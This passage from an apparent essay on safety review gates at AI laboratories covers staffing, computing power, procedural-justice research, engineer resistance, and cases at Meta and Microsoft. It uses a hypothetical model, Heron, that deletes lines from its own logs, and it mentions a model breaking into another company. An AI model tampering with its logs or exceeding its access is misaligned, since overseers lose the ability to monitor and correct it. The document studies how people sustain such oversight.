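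That last finding suggests that the budget can grow or shrink. A researcher who has just watched a model break into another company will probably accept more checks than an accountant who has to change his password again. In August 2026 Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, said there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" at the AI laboratories, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Shipper was an outsider describing other people's views, but if he was right, the summer's controls arrived when staff were unusually willing to tolerate them. Staff could find the same controls much harder to tolerate a year later if most of the alerts have turned out to be false.

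Someone who stops complying is not necessarily careless. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites Cormac Herley's argument that users who reject security advice are acting rationally in economic terms. An engineer may likewise be right that a particular check is a waste of time. But an overloaded engineer may also drop the checks that matter, because she no longer has the patience to tell them from the ones that don't.

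### Moving people to safety work

When a staffing control takes engineers off a project, the project loses much of what they know about it. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Where necessary, this effort took priority over other work, including research. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic described these moves publicly at the end of August, after most had ended.

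Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic does not say how long each engineer was away. If the 150 engineers were away for two months on average, the product teams gave up 25 engineer-years of work.

The reassignments Amodei announced in November affected the people who build models more directly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders. The article doesn't give team sizes, so we can't tell what share of its people each team lost.

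These moves are consistent with the six-week training delay, since a company can more easily spare pretraining engineers when the next run is some way off. Scripps News describes the extra weeks as time for staffing and technical changes. But the moves could also prolong the delay if the run cannot start without the engineers who were reassigned.

In April the security team set the direction. Press reports attribute the November decision to Anthropic or Amodei but don't say who picked the individuals. Neither Anthropic's post nor Mathur's article says whether anyone volunteered, and neither quotes an engineer who moved, a manager who lost staff or anyone on a receiving team. The April moves had an end condition, but Mathur mentions none for November.

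Exit criteria are probably a better way to decide when the safety work ends than a fixed date, since a manager cannot reclaim his engineers just because a launch is approaching. But they are harder on the engineers, who cannot tell their old team when they will be back. They also give everyone a reason to declare the criteria met, so it matters who checks whether they have been.

Someone reassigned to the safety team after a year on pretraining knows things about it that a reviewer would struggle to find out. That knowledge could make reviewers less dependent on the development team, but newcomers need training, which takes existing reviewers away from reviews. In the queue with A = 8 and C = 10, the mean time to a decision is half a week. If training cuts capacity to nine reviews a week, the mean time doubles to a week. If capacity reaches 12 once the newcomers can work alone, it falls to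 a quarter of a week. A short reassignment may end before the safety team has benefited much.

Many employees seem to have wanted a slower pace. Anthropic says that many of its staff signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing across the industry. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. But a researcher who signs a letter about the whole industry may still resent having to leave her own project, particularly if she joined the company to work on it.

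Research on broken promises at work suggests what that resentment could do. A psychological contract is what an employee believes the employer owes her, including things nobody wrote down. *The impact of an employee's psychological contract breach on compliance* (2023) found that employees who felt a greater breach of this contract intended to comply less with information security policies. The breach made them less favourable to compliance and less likely to see it as fair, but it did not change how strongly other people's expectations or the certainty of punishment influenced them.

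The study is not about transfers, and intentions only roughly predict behavior, but this pattern would be bad for a review gate. The threat of punishment may be enough to make Ines fill in every field on the release form, but it won't do much to make her mention three odd test runs that don't fit any field. To do that, she has to think the review is worthwhile and fair. A company that moves people against their will could therefore keep its employees' compliance but lose some of their cooperation, and their forms would look just as complete as before.

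An engineer has less reason to feel cheated by a transfer if she heard at her job interview that safety work might sometimes take priority, or if she knows when she can return.

### Moving computing power

Developers can also shift computing power to safety work. In August OpenAI said it was increasing the amount devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The report gives no figure, so nobody outside the company could tell later whether the increase was large or lasted.

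Even a team promised a specific share of resources may not receive it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise covered four years but did not specify how much the team would get each year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and the press reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. If so, the team could mainly use the promise to support its requests for computing power, which other people still decided.

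OpenAI's monitoring rule, by contrast, bars certain work from running without monitoring. The monitors therefore need computing power whenever a development team runs the model, and the safety team does not have to persuade research managers each time. This makes the commitment much harder to neglect, but it covers only monitoring. Longer-term research into why models misbehave still has to compete with model training for the same machines, and it is easy to postpone because nothing stops working when it is late.

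A company can also reallocate access to new models. Mathur reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model may help build its successors, but exempts security, alignment and safety work from the wait once it has cleared the model for internal use. For up to two weeks, safety researchers can therefore have a better tool than their colleagues who work on capabilities. The advantage may be small, but it gives an ambitious researcher a reason to want a transfer to safety work.

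## Why being heard affects whether people accept a decision

People judge an unwelcome decision both by its effect on them and by how it was made, especially by whether they had a chance to speak first. A two-week delay will annoy a development team however well the reviewers behave, but the team's reaction also depends on how the reviewers reached the decision. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, in legal disputes, experiments with students and surveys of ordinary workplaces.

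### What makes a procedure fair

In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published a book on how people in legal disputes react to different procedures. They distinguished process control, which is the chance to present one's arguments with enough time to do it properly, from decision control, which is a say in the ruling itself. They found that people would give up decision control as long as they kept process control, a result that later researchers called the voice effect. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) reviews 183 studies of fairness at work and describes the voice effect as one of the most replicated findings in the field.

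This is encouraging for review gates, because a blocking review deliberately takes decision control away from the development team but can still leave it plenty of process control. When the reviewers in the earlier example delayed Heron's launch over the deleted log lines, they reasonably gave Ines no say in the decision, but they also never asked her about the suspected bug.

Gerald Leventhal extended the idea from courts to organisations. In 1980 he proposed six criteria that a procedure should meet for people to see it as fair, only one of which covers voice.

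| Criterion | What it requires | What Ines might ask about the review |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for different people and at different times | Did the team next door also wait two weeks when its model did this? |
| Freedom from bias | A decision-maker with no stake in the result | Does the reviewer look good if he blocks something this quarter? |
| Accuracy | Correct information, which the decision-maker actually uses | Has anyone checked the test software for a bug? |
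| Correctability | A way to change a flawed decision | If it was a bug, who can lift the delay? |
| Ethics | Respect for ordinary moral standards | Did they go through my private messages to find this? |
| Representation | Attention to the views of the people affected | Did anyone ask us before deciding? |

The questions overlap in practice. Ines knows more than anyone about the suspected bug, so a reviewer who doesn't ask her will probably fail on accuracy as well as representation.

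Later researchers added two criteria that depend more on the reviewer's conduct than on the rules. Interpersonal justice concerns whether the reviewer treats people politely and with respect. Informational justice concerns whether the reviewer explains the decision truthfully and in enough detail.

### Two experiments on voice

People who speak before a decision sometimes change it, which makes it hard to tell whether they value being heard or getting a better result. To separate the two, Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal (*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, 1990). Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was final, and some not at all. The students then rated how fair the arrangement was and how much control they felt they had.

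Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Feelings of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. So people seem to value a hearing for its own sake, and to value it more when it might change something. However, the students had little to lose. An engineer who has spent six months on a model may be much less grateful for a chance to comment on a decision that is already final.

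*Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) tested people in a position closer to hers: 109 middle and upper-level managers in 20 existing teams, who worked on a strategy exercise under a leader. The experiment varied whether the leader's decision reflected what the members wanted and whether the leader visibly considered their views. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes how leaders showed this consideration, for example by listening actively, taking notes and rephrasing what members had said.

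Consideration and influence each affected how fair the procedure seemed, and through that, the members' commitment to the decision, attachment to the team and trust in the leader. Perceived fairness explained only part of these effects, so something else about the leader's behaviour mattered too.

The result is useful because people who are committed to a decision could cooperate with it and not just comply. But the study had only 20 teams, or five for each of the four combinations of consideration and influence if they were divided evenly, and teammates tend to affect one another's answers.

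### What the correlations measure

Surveys cover far more people in real jobs, though they are weaker evidence about causes. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) combined results from 493 samples. In most of the studies, employees rated how fairly their supervisor or company made decisions, and researchers compared those ratings with other attitudes and with behaviour at work. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

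| Compared with procedural justice | What researchers measured | Correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the supervisor | Willingness to be vulnerable to the supervisor, or confidence in what the supervisor will do | 0.56 | 31 |
| Commitment to the organisation | Emotional attachment to the employer | 0.45 | 105 |
| Citizenship behaviour | Helpful acts that the employer cannot easily demand and may not reward | 0.23 | 71 |
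| Task performance | How well people carry out their formal duties | 0.19 | 57 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Theft, sabotage, rule-breaking and similar acts | −0.23 | 30 |

Fair procedure is therefore much more closely related to how people feel than to what they do. Suppose we divide employees into two equal halves by how fair they find their company's procedures, and all the measures follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.56, about 69% of the half who see the procedures as fairer would also be in the more trusting half. With a correlation of 0.23, only about 57% of them would be in the half who show more citizenship behaviour, compared with 50% by chance.

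Cooperation with a review is closest to citizenship behaviour, because much of it is voluntary, so the lower number is probably more relevant to a safety team. A company that judges its reviews by how much staff trust the reviewers may overestimate how much cooperation it has gained. Even a modest effect could be worthwhile, though, if one volunteered result prevents a serious accident.

These correlations also do not show what causes what. An engineer who already trusts her manager may see his procedures as fairer, and an employee in a bad mood may give low scores to everything on the questionnaire.

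A review usually affects a whole team at once, and shared opinions may matter more than individual ones. *Fairness at the Collective Level*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found a correlation of 0.40 between a unit's shared sense of fairness and its effectiveness. Effectiveness included both how a unit worked together and what it produced.

Voice appears to matter less when researchers separate it from the rest of a fair procedure. In their 2001 review, Colquitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between process control, or voice, and how fair people thought a procedure was. They then estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant, including the fairness of the result. On a scale where 1 would be a very strong effect, process control had an effect of only 0.03, compared with 0.30 for Leventhal's criteria and 0.26 for respectful treatment.

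This suggests that a hearing does little good by itself if the reviewer is biased, badly informed or rude, but reviewers still have reason to listen. One of Leventhal's criteria is that the decision-maker takes people's views into account, so holding his criteria constant also removes some of the effect of voice.

### Influence or respect

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people want to be heard. The instrumental explanation, which goes back to Thibaut and Walker, is that speaking improves one's chance of a good result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that people can tolerate a bad result today if they are optimistic about later ones, and that a fair procedure makes later results look better and more predictable. Ines might lose the argument about Heron without much resentment if the reviewer's questions convinced her that she could win the next one with good evidence.

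Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the other explanation, group value theory, in 1988. They argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and that a respectful hearing is a sign of good standing. On this view, a dismissive reviewer does damage even when he approves the launch, because the engineers learn that the company doesn't value their judgment.

The evidence supports both explanations. The students who spoke too late to change their goal still saw the procedure as fairer, which is hard to explain by influence alone. But they rated it less fair than did students who spoke in time, so influence seems to matter as well. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak depended on the characteristics of the authority who would hear the grievance. An engineer may therefore want different things from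 a meeting with a reviewer and one with the chief executive.

If being heard matters mainly because it makes people feel respected, a safety team could gain most of the benefit by training its reviewers to listen well. If it matters mainly because it lets people influence the decision, reviewers have to change their decisions sometimes, and engineers have to be able to see that they do.

### When the answer is no

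A fair procedure matters most when the result is bad. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples from very different settings and found that this pattern was the most common. The numbers below, invented to illustrate the pattern, show a development team's support for the safety team on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Reviewers approve the launch | Reviewers refuse the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fair process | 8 | 7 |
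| Unfair process | 7 | 3 |

In this example, a fair process adds only one point of support for the safety team when the reviewers approve the launch, but four when they refuse it. A refusal lowers support by one point if the process is fair and by four if it is unfair. Teams that passed easily may therefore say that the review process is fine, even though most of the loss of support is among teams that failed.

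Studies of real decisions have looked at layoffs, court cases and smoking bans. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) covers people who had lost their jobs, people who knew they soon would and people who had kept their jobs through a layoff. In all three groups, those who thought the procedure was unfair reacted more negatively the worse the outcome was for them. Among those who thought it was relatively fair, the severity of the outcome was unrelated to their reactions.

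One study in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review is especially similar to a safety review, because experts were judging other experts' work. It covered 106 researchers who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and been either rejected or invited to revise. The quality of the explanation had a larger effect on how fair the result seemed to researchers who were rejected than to those invited to revise.

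Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory offers one reason for the pattern. People resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good justification for the one they got. If nobody asked Ines about the bug, she can tell herself that one question would have saved the launch, which is much harder to believe if a reviewer checked for the bug and didn't find it.

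Brockner and Wiesenfeld show that the pattern is common, but not how large the effect is. They decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different reactions. Their table also includes only studies that found a statistically significant combined effect on at least one main measure, though they name several others that found no such effect or the reverse. One of the included studies, of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, tested 18 combinations and found a significant effect in five.

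### The limits of a fair hearing

Folger and his colleagues also described what they called the frustration effect. If people get repeated chances to speak but the unfair result never changes, they may judge the procedure more harshly than if nobody had asked for their views. This effect seems to be less common than the ordinary voice effect, and more likely when people discover that their peers also find the result unfair. Members of a development team with its own Slack channel will quickly find out if their peers feel this way.

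A team can reach this point even if the reviewers do listen. Suppose the reviewers change 10% of their decisions after hearing an objection, and each case is independent. A team that objects four times still has about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of seeing no change. Its members could reasonably conclude that the meetings are just for show, because the successful objections all came from other teams.

Fairness can also make a refusal more painful. Brockner (2002), in *Making sense of procedural fairness*, argues that a fair process makes people's support for the decision-maker depend less on the result, but can make their opinion of themselves depend on it more. In a study of 69 undergraduates who had just received exam results, self-esteem depended more on the result when the process was fair. An engineer who fails a careless review can blame the reviewers, but after a careful one she may have to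 accept that her work wasn't good enough. A safety team should probably expect some unhappiness even when it has done everything right.

Much of the evidence also comes from people unlike AI engineers. Most of the laboratory experiments that Brockner and Wiesenfeld list used undergraduates, and many studies relied on participants' reports of their own attitudes. Some studies measured behaviour instead. In one, 102 undergraduates did clerical work for either fair pay or too little, and the researcher measured how much money they took beyond what they were due. They stole the most when low pay was combined with an unfair procedure. But taking a few dollars is very different from hiding a test result from a reviewer.

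Researchers have also disagreed about how to measure fairness. BizMagazine's *Finding the Fairness Formula* quotes a psychologist who called this a "toothbrush problem", because each scholar used only their own measure. Two surveys of "procedural justice" may therefore have measured quite different things.

The most troubling objection is that a procedure that seems fair can pacify people about a bad decision. If, as the layoff studies suggest, people who think a procedure is fair react the same way however severe the outcome, a considerate manager could do them a great deal of harm before they protested. The leaders in the strategy exercise could take notes and restate people's points without intending to act on them, and any manager could learn to do the same.

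Good treatment could lead people on either side of a review gate to accept a bad decision. Engineers might accept a pointless delay because the reviewer was pleasant to them. More seriously, a reviewer with good evidence of danger might stop objecting because the chief executive listened patiently for an hour before launching anyway. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether a gate works, and a company that only surveys its staff about fairness would miss both problems.

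### One refusal delivered in three ways

Suppose Ines's team wants to start a reinforcement learning run on Heron on Monday. The central safety team refuses because its monitors cannot yet read the output of one tool the model will use. The repair will take three weeks. The decision and its real reason are the same in every version of this example.

In the first version, a message arrives on Friday evening: "Run not approved. Resubmit when monitoring is complete." Nobody has spoken to the team.

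In the second, a reviewer calls on Wednesday, before anyone has decided, explains the problem and asks what might solve it. Ines suggests running the first week without the tool. The reviewer tries this on a small sample of tasks and finds that most can't be done without the tool. On Friday he shows her the results and refuses the run.

In the third, the safety team decides on Tuesday. The reviewer meets Ines on Wednesday, tells her that the decision is final and asks for her views anyway. He listens for 40 minutes, takes notes and accurately repeats her suggestion back to her, but nobody tests it.

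The instrumental explanation predicts that Ines will accept the decision most readily in the second version, because her suggestion might have saved the run. It predicts little difference between the other two, since she could not affect the decision in either. She might still accept it slightly more readily in the third if she believes her comments will influence the next review.

Group value theory predicts a bigger gap between the Friday message and the late meeting. In the meeting, the reviewer gave Ines his time and was honest with her, which suggests that the company takes her seriously even though he couldn't offer her any influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results suggest that the early call would be best, the late meeting next and the message worst, which fits a mixture of the two explanations.

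Referent cognitions theory focuses on what happened to Ines's suggestion. After the early call, she knows it would have failed. After the Friday message or the late meeting, she can still believe the run would have started on Monday if somebody had tried her idea. Courtesy in the late meeting may soften her resentment, but it doesn't show her whether the idea would have worked. A few hours of testing might make her more willing to accept the refusal than another 40 minutes of listening would.

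The frustration effect could change the order over time. Ines may find the first late meeting considerate. But if nothing she says in the first five makes any difference, by the sixth she may prefer the Friday message because it doesn't take up her Wednesday afternoon.

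## How engineers come to avoid or resist review

Few engineers set out to defeat a safety review, and interview studies suggest that resistance develops gradually. A requirement arrives late or seems irrelevant, nobody gives a useful answer to the team's objections, and the team starts to tell the reviewers less. Because the reviewers know less, they ask for more documents, which the team fills in without much thought.

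This sequence of steps combines separate accounts, because none of the studies below followed one team through all of them. Some links between the steps have much better support than others. The accounts concern responsible AI teams at ordinary technology companies. Most come from the reviewers, and engineers might describe the same events quite differently.

### Requirements that come late or seem irrelevant

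*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom focused on AI ethics. The companies in the study had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Most interviewees found product teams friendly, but the teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when any serious change would have to be rushed. One interviewee thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the two sides talked much earlier, and wondered why teams came to review so late.

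Some engineers may come to review late because they don't know the reviewers exist. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but it suggests that some of those who come late aren't trying to avoid review.

Short planning horizons make the problem worse. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023, all current or recent AI ethics workers at eight technology companies. Product teams typically planned between two weeks and three months ahead, while ethics staff wanted to prepare for problems much further off. One scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

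Engineers can also find a requirement irrelevant even when it reaches them on time. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and one activist group, 16 people in all, play a card game about how imaginary AI products could go wrong. They then interviewed 15 of the players about how the game differed from real discussions at work. The researchers wanted to know what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may legitimately raise a concern.

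At work, teams usually limited the concerns they addressed by "scope". Calling a concern out of scope meant that the team could not or would not act on it, even if it was real. One participant said engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as "an edge case, that's never going to happen".

Dismissing a problem as an edge case is often sensible, because a review that considered every remote possibility would never end. It is riskier in a review of severe harm, where the events that matter most are expected to be rare. Heron deleted lines from its own log in three runs out of 200, which would be an edge case by the standards of an ordinary product.

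### Objections that get no answer

Ali and colleagues describe ethics staff recommending fairness toolkits, software that compares how well a model works for different groups of people. Some engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was no clear answer and no legal standard. A reviewer who admits this is being honest, but an engineer with a launch date still can't tell when her model is good enough to pass.

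In more than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found that guidelines, tools or policies were too abstract for real development work. One of these studies surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development.

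Reviewers' objections go unanswered too. Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Others tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. People accept an unwelcome decision more easily if someone has listened to them first, and neither side seems to have felt heard in these exchanges.

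The next link, that teams become less open when their objections are ignored, has the weakest support. This is plausible and fits the research on fair procedures, but the interviewers spoke to very few people whose work had been reviewed.

### The team shows less

There is better evidence that reviewers often see too little, whatever the cause. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had to audit a product without access to a version that behaved like the one customers would use, and the only effective method was to write scripts that collected the product's outputs from outside. Another participant's team tried to track launch dates, but product teams sometimes kept them secret. Some product teams settled ethical questions without consulting the ethics staff, which led to duplicated work and fixes that missed the underlying problem. The ethics staff sometimes had to redo these fixes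 completely.

Some of this was unintentional. Companies often kept poor records of their models, and in some cases the original developers had left and nobody fully understood the system any more. Building good tools for testing an unfinished product takes engineering time that a team may not have. A reviewer who can't get access can't easily tell whether a team is secretive or disorganised.

People also hold back for reasons that have little to do with the reviewers. A participant in Widder and colleagues' study, whose team gave ethical guidance on the company's products, had seen staff discuss hypothetical cases freely in training sessions. When the conversation turned to their own projects, they became defensive and stopped listing everything that could go wrong, because they worried about how the project would look. A woman on another team had heard that she was "too negative at work"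 and now saved her disagreements for the matters she felt most strongly about.

Several participants spoke more freely when no manager was present, although one team that played the game with its manager reported no such difficulty.

This kind of caution is a serious problem for a review gate because weak signals are the first thing engineers stop reporting. An engineer who raises only her gravest concerns would tell the reviewers if Heron broke into another company, but she probably wouldn't mention three odd runs that might be caused by a bug.

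### More forms with less in them

Reviewers who can't see a system tend to ask for a written description of it. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study tried to record which models their companies had, what data the models used and who was responsible for them. At one company, participants surveyed the models' owners and engineers as a first step towards assessing risk. Companies with more developed procedures required documents such as risk assessments and test results before a release.

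Some of this paperwork was useful. Senior leaders at these companies read it closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Companies also ask for documents for other reasons, including new laws, so a longer form doesn't prove that anyone withheld information.

But a form mostly collects answers to questions the reviewers already thought of. Suppose that, after an incident, the central safety team expands Heron's release form from three fields to 30, each of which takes 20 minutes. The form now takes ten hours, and it still has no field for deleted log lines unless somebody has told the reviewers about them. The extra hours also use up some of the compliance budget described earlier, so Ines may be less likely to volunteer the log deletions than when the form was short.

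A team may comply only on paper, sometimes without realising it. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the ones they had picked to justify calling their model fair. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. Some of these people presumably thought they had done what the rule required, and a reviewer who knew no more than they did would have agreed.

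Quick fixes can serve the same purpose. One company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its most important new products. The list broke other company systems, which suggests nobody had tested it properly. Another participant guessed that product teams would choose this sort of fix nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved.

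Formal requirements don't always end this way. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought that a checklist changed little by itself but could alert an expert, who would then have a proper conversation with the team. According to Deng and colleagues, some developers now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employers help them learn how.

### Why people resist

Deadlines and rewards are the best-documented reasons engineers avoid or resist review. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described launch dates that leaders had set to beat investors' expectations, and promotions that depended on a few headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One doctoral student had interned on a team that wanted to slow down parts of a social product. The team was supposed to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving those parts alone than by slowing them down, and he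 never saw evidence that strong during his internship. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI work had a lower priority than other AI development.

An engineer who skips a check to meet a launch deadline may fully agree with the check's purpose. A lecture on AI risk won't help her if her problem is a lack of time.

Engineers may also resist review because they doubt the reviewers' expertise. Some product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study believed that they knew their own systems best and could therefore make the best ethical decisions about them. Product teams usually do know their systems best, but someone can understand a model perfectly and still misjudge how a criminal would use it. Technical status can also silence critics before anyone disputes their concerns. A woman without an engineering background told Widder and colleagues that when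 an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken.

Other teams disagree about the risk. Many product leaders saw the ethics staff's concerns as hypothetical. In one case, a scientist wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product, but the product team considered that function an exciting selling point. After some argument, the team kept the function and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. I wouldn't call this resistance to review, because both sides had stated their views openly.

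Losing autonomy can annoy people even when they don't object to the requirement itself. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams resented outsiders telling them "what's right on our platform". Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who bristled when asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He replied that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His confidence looks misplaced, but his concern about how much a small team can audit was reasonable.

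Interest in the technical work is the motive with the least evidence. A participant in Widder and colleagues' study described large company meetings where a presentation of new technology filled the chat with praise, which made it hard to raise a concern. Deng and colleagues reviewed several studies in which practitioners had colleagues who avoided responsible AI work because other work came with more resources, not necessarily because it was more interesting. Some engineers probably neglect review forms because they want to get back to an unsolved problem, but it is unclear how often this happens.

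### When the objection is right

Engineers who doubt their reviewers are sometimes right. More than 120 studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that practitioners often lacked the expertise for responsible AI work, even when it was their job. Product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn broad principles into instructions developers could use.

A safeguard can also do harm. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that blocking or changing a system's outputs because they contain certain identity terms lowers the company's risk of offending someone, but can also erase the people those terms describe. A developer who objects to such a filter may be protecting users better than the person who asked for it.

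Other objections are reasonable but turn out to be wrong. A trust and safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study often met product teams who feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate. He didn't find that this happened in practice. He is not a neutral judge, but both sides could at least test whether the teams were right.

Suppose the reviewers now know about Heron's log deletions and require a scan of every run. The scan catches 90% of the runs in which Heron tampers with its log. It also flags 5% of harmless runs, because an ordinary clean-up program sometimes deletes old lines. If Heron tampers in one run out of 1,000, in 10,000 runs the scan flags nine real cases and about 500 harmless ones. Ines's team has to read roughly 57 alerts to find each real one.

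Ines has good grounds to complain. If she shows the reviewers these numbers and suggests that the scan ignore the clean-up program, she is cooperating, even though she wants a weaker rule. The reviewers might still refuse, for instance because Heron could start the clean-up program itself to hide what it had done. If she instead closes the alerts unread, her complaint is just as justified, but the reviewers can't act on it, and they will believe that somebody is checking the alerts.

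### How far the findings apply to frontier laboratories

Most of the companies in these studies are anonymous, so some may also build frontier models. But the interviewees mainly discussed fairness, privacy and harmful content, and most had little formal power. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants saw their role as providing information and thought product managers should make the final decision, so a product team could ignore them openly.

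A review that can block a launch would be harder to ignore at a frontier laboratory. This might make resistance rarer, but it could also make it less visible. A team loses little by showing a bad result to reviewers who can only advise. If the reviewers can stop a launch, the same result could delay the team by weeks, so the team has more reason to keep quiet. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody has measured the effect.

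Attitudes to the risk probably carry over less well to frontier laboratories, where some researchers press for caution themselves, as OpenAI's reportedly did over GPT-6.1 Astra. Time pressure and reviewers' dependence on the development team for access should carry over much better, since both exist there whatever the staff believe.

The timing of any future study will also matter. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff temporarily gained unusual influence over products during crises, such as a public scandal or unrest. Any extra patience with controls that followed the incidents of summer 2026 may fade too.

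### A publication dispute at Meta

In 2025, Meta began requiring researchers at its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) to pass an additional review before publishing their work, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. Six people told the publication that some members of the laboratory saw the change as a restriction on their freedom to share research. According to two people, Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR and was its chief scientist, was so bothered by the changes that he told colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign.

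Meta gave a different account. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a spokesperson described research as a main pillar of the company's AI organisation and denied that Meta had prevented researchers from publishing. The two accounts can both be true, since a review can slow or discourage publication without forbidding it.

This dispute concerned publication, not safety. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. A researcher who objects to that might willingly let a safety team examine a dangerous model. LeCun may also have had other reasons to leave. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was partly reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratories.

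The case still illustrates lost autonomy. The researchers were used to publishing with less interference, so they experienced the review as a loss. Staff who had joined under the stricter rule might have found it normal. A frontier laboratory that adds a safety gate to work people used to do freely could meet the same reaction, even if its reasons are much better.

### A GPT-4 test that reportedly bypassed a safety board

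In the other case, which does concern safety, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this account to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The users did not know they were trying the new model, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

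Microsoft has described the same board, the Deployment Safety Board, as a comprehensive review process that it and OpenAI set up in 2021, well before any regulation required one. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Microsoft says they used this process for GPT-4.

This could be true even if the Indian test went ahead without approval, because the board might have reviewed GPT-4 for a later release. Although a company might also argue that a limited test is not a release, this one exposed members of the public to the model, and pre-release review is supposed to control that exposure.

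Evidence of an early test in India emerged long before the *New Yorker* investigation. Fortune (2023) reported that users there appeared to have encountered Microsoft's chatbot months before its strange behaviour made headlines elsewhere. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test, or what it might have learned from users' feedback. If the board had considered the test in advance, it could have set conditions and asked to see that feedback.

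In a separate case, The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft added GPT-4 to the public version of Bing despite OpenAI's warning that inaccurate and strange answers might take time to reduce. That was a disagreement about a launch, whereas the complaint about India is that Microsoft bypassed the review.

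The Indian test is closer to product teams settling ethical questions on their own than to an engineer hiding a bad result. Managers probably decided to test the unreleased model on the public against a partner's advice. The engineers who ran the test may not have known that a board was supposed to approve it first.

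## What happens when safety concerns are overruled

Senior managers rarely have to reject a reviewer's recommendation openly. They can set the launch date before testing starts, or answer a warning with a reminder about the schedule. Either can affect the people involved in much the same way as an override, though neither looks like one in the records.

An override like the one in the Heron example can leave a reviewer doubting that his work matters, and the frustration effect may deepen that doubt if overrides keep happening. Ines's colleagues see that her three odd runs caused two tense days and the launch went ahead anyway, so they find it easier not to look for odd runs next time.

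Even when managers have good reasons for overruling a safety concern, colleagues on other teams see only that someone found a problem and the model was released on time, so they can't tell the decision from a reckless one.

### A week to test GPT-4o

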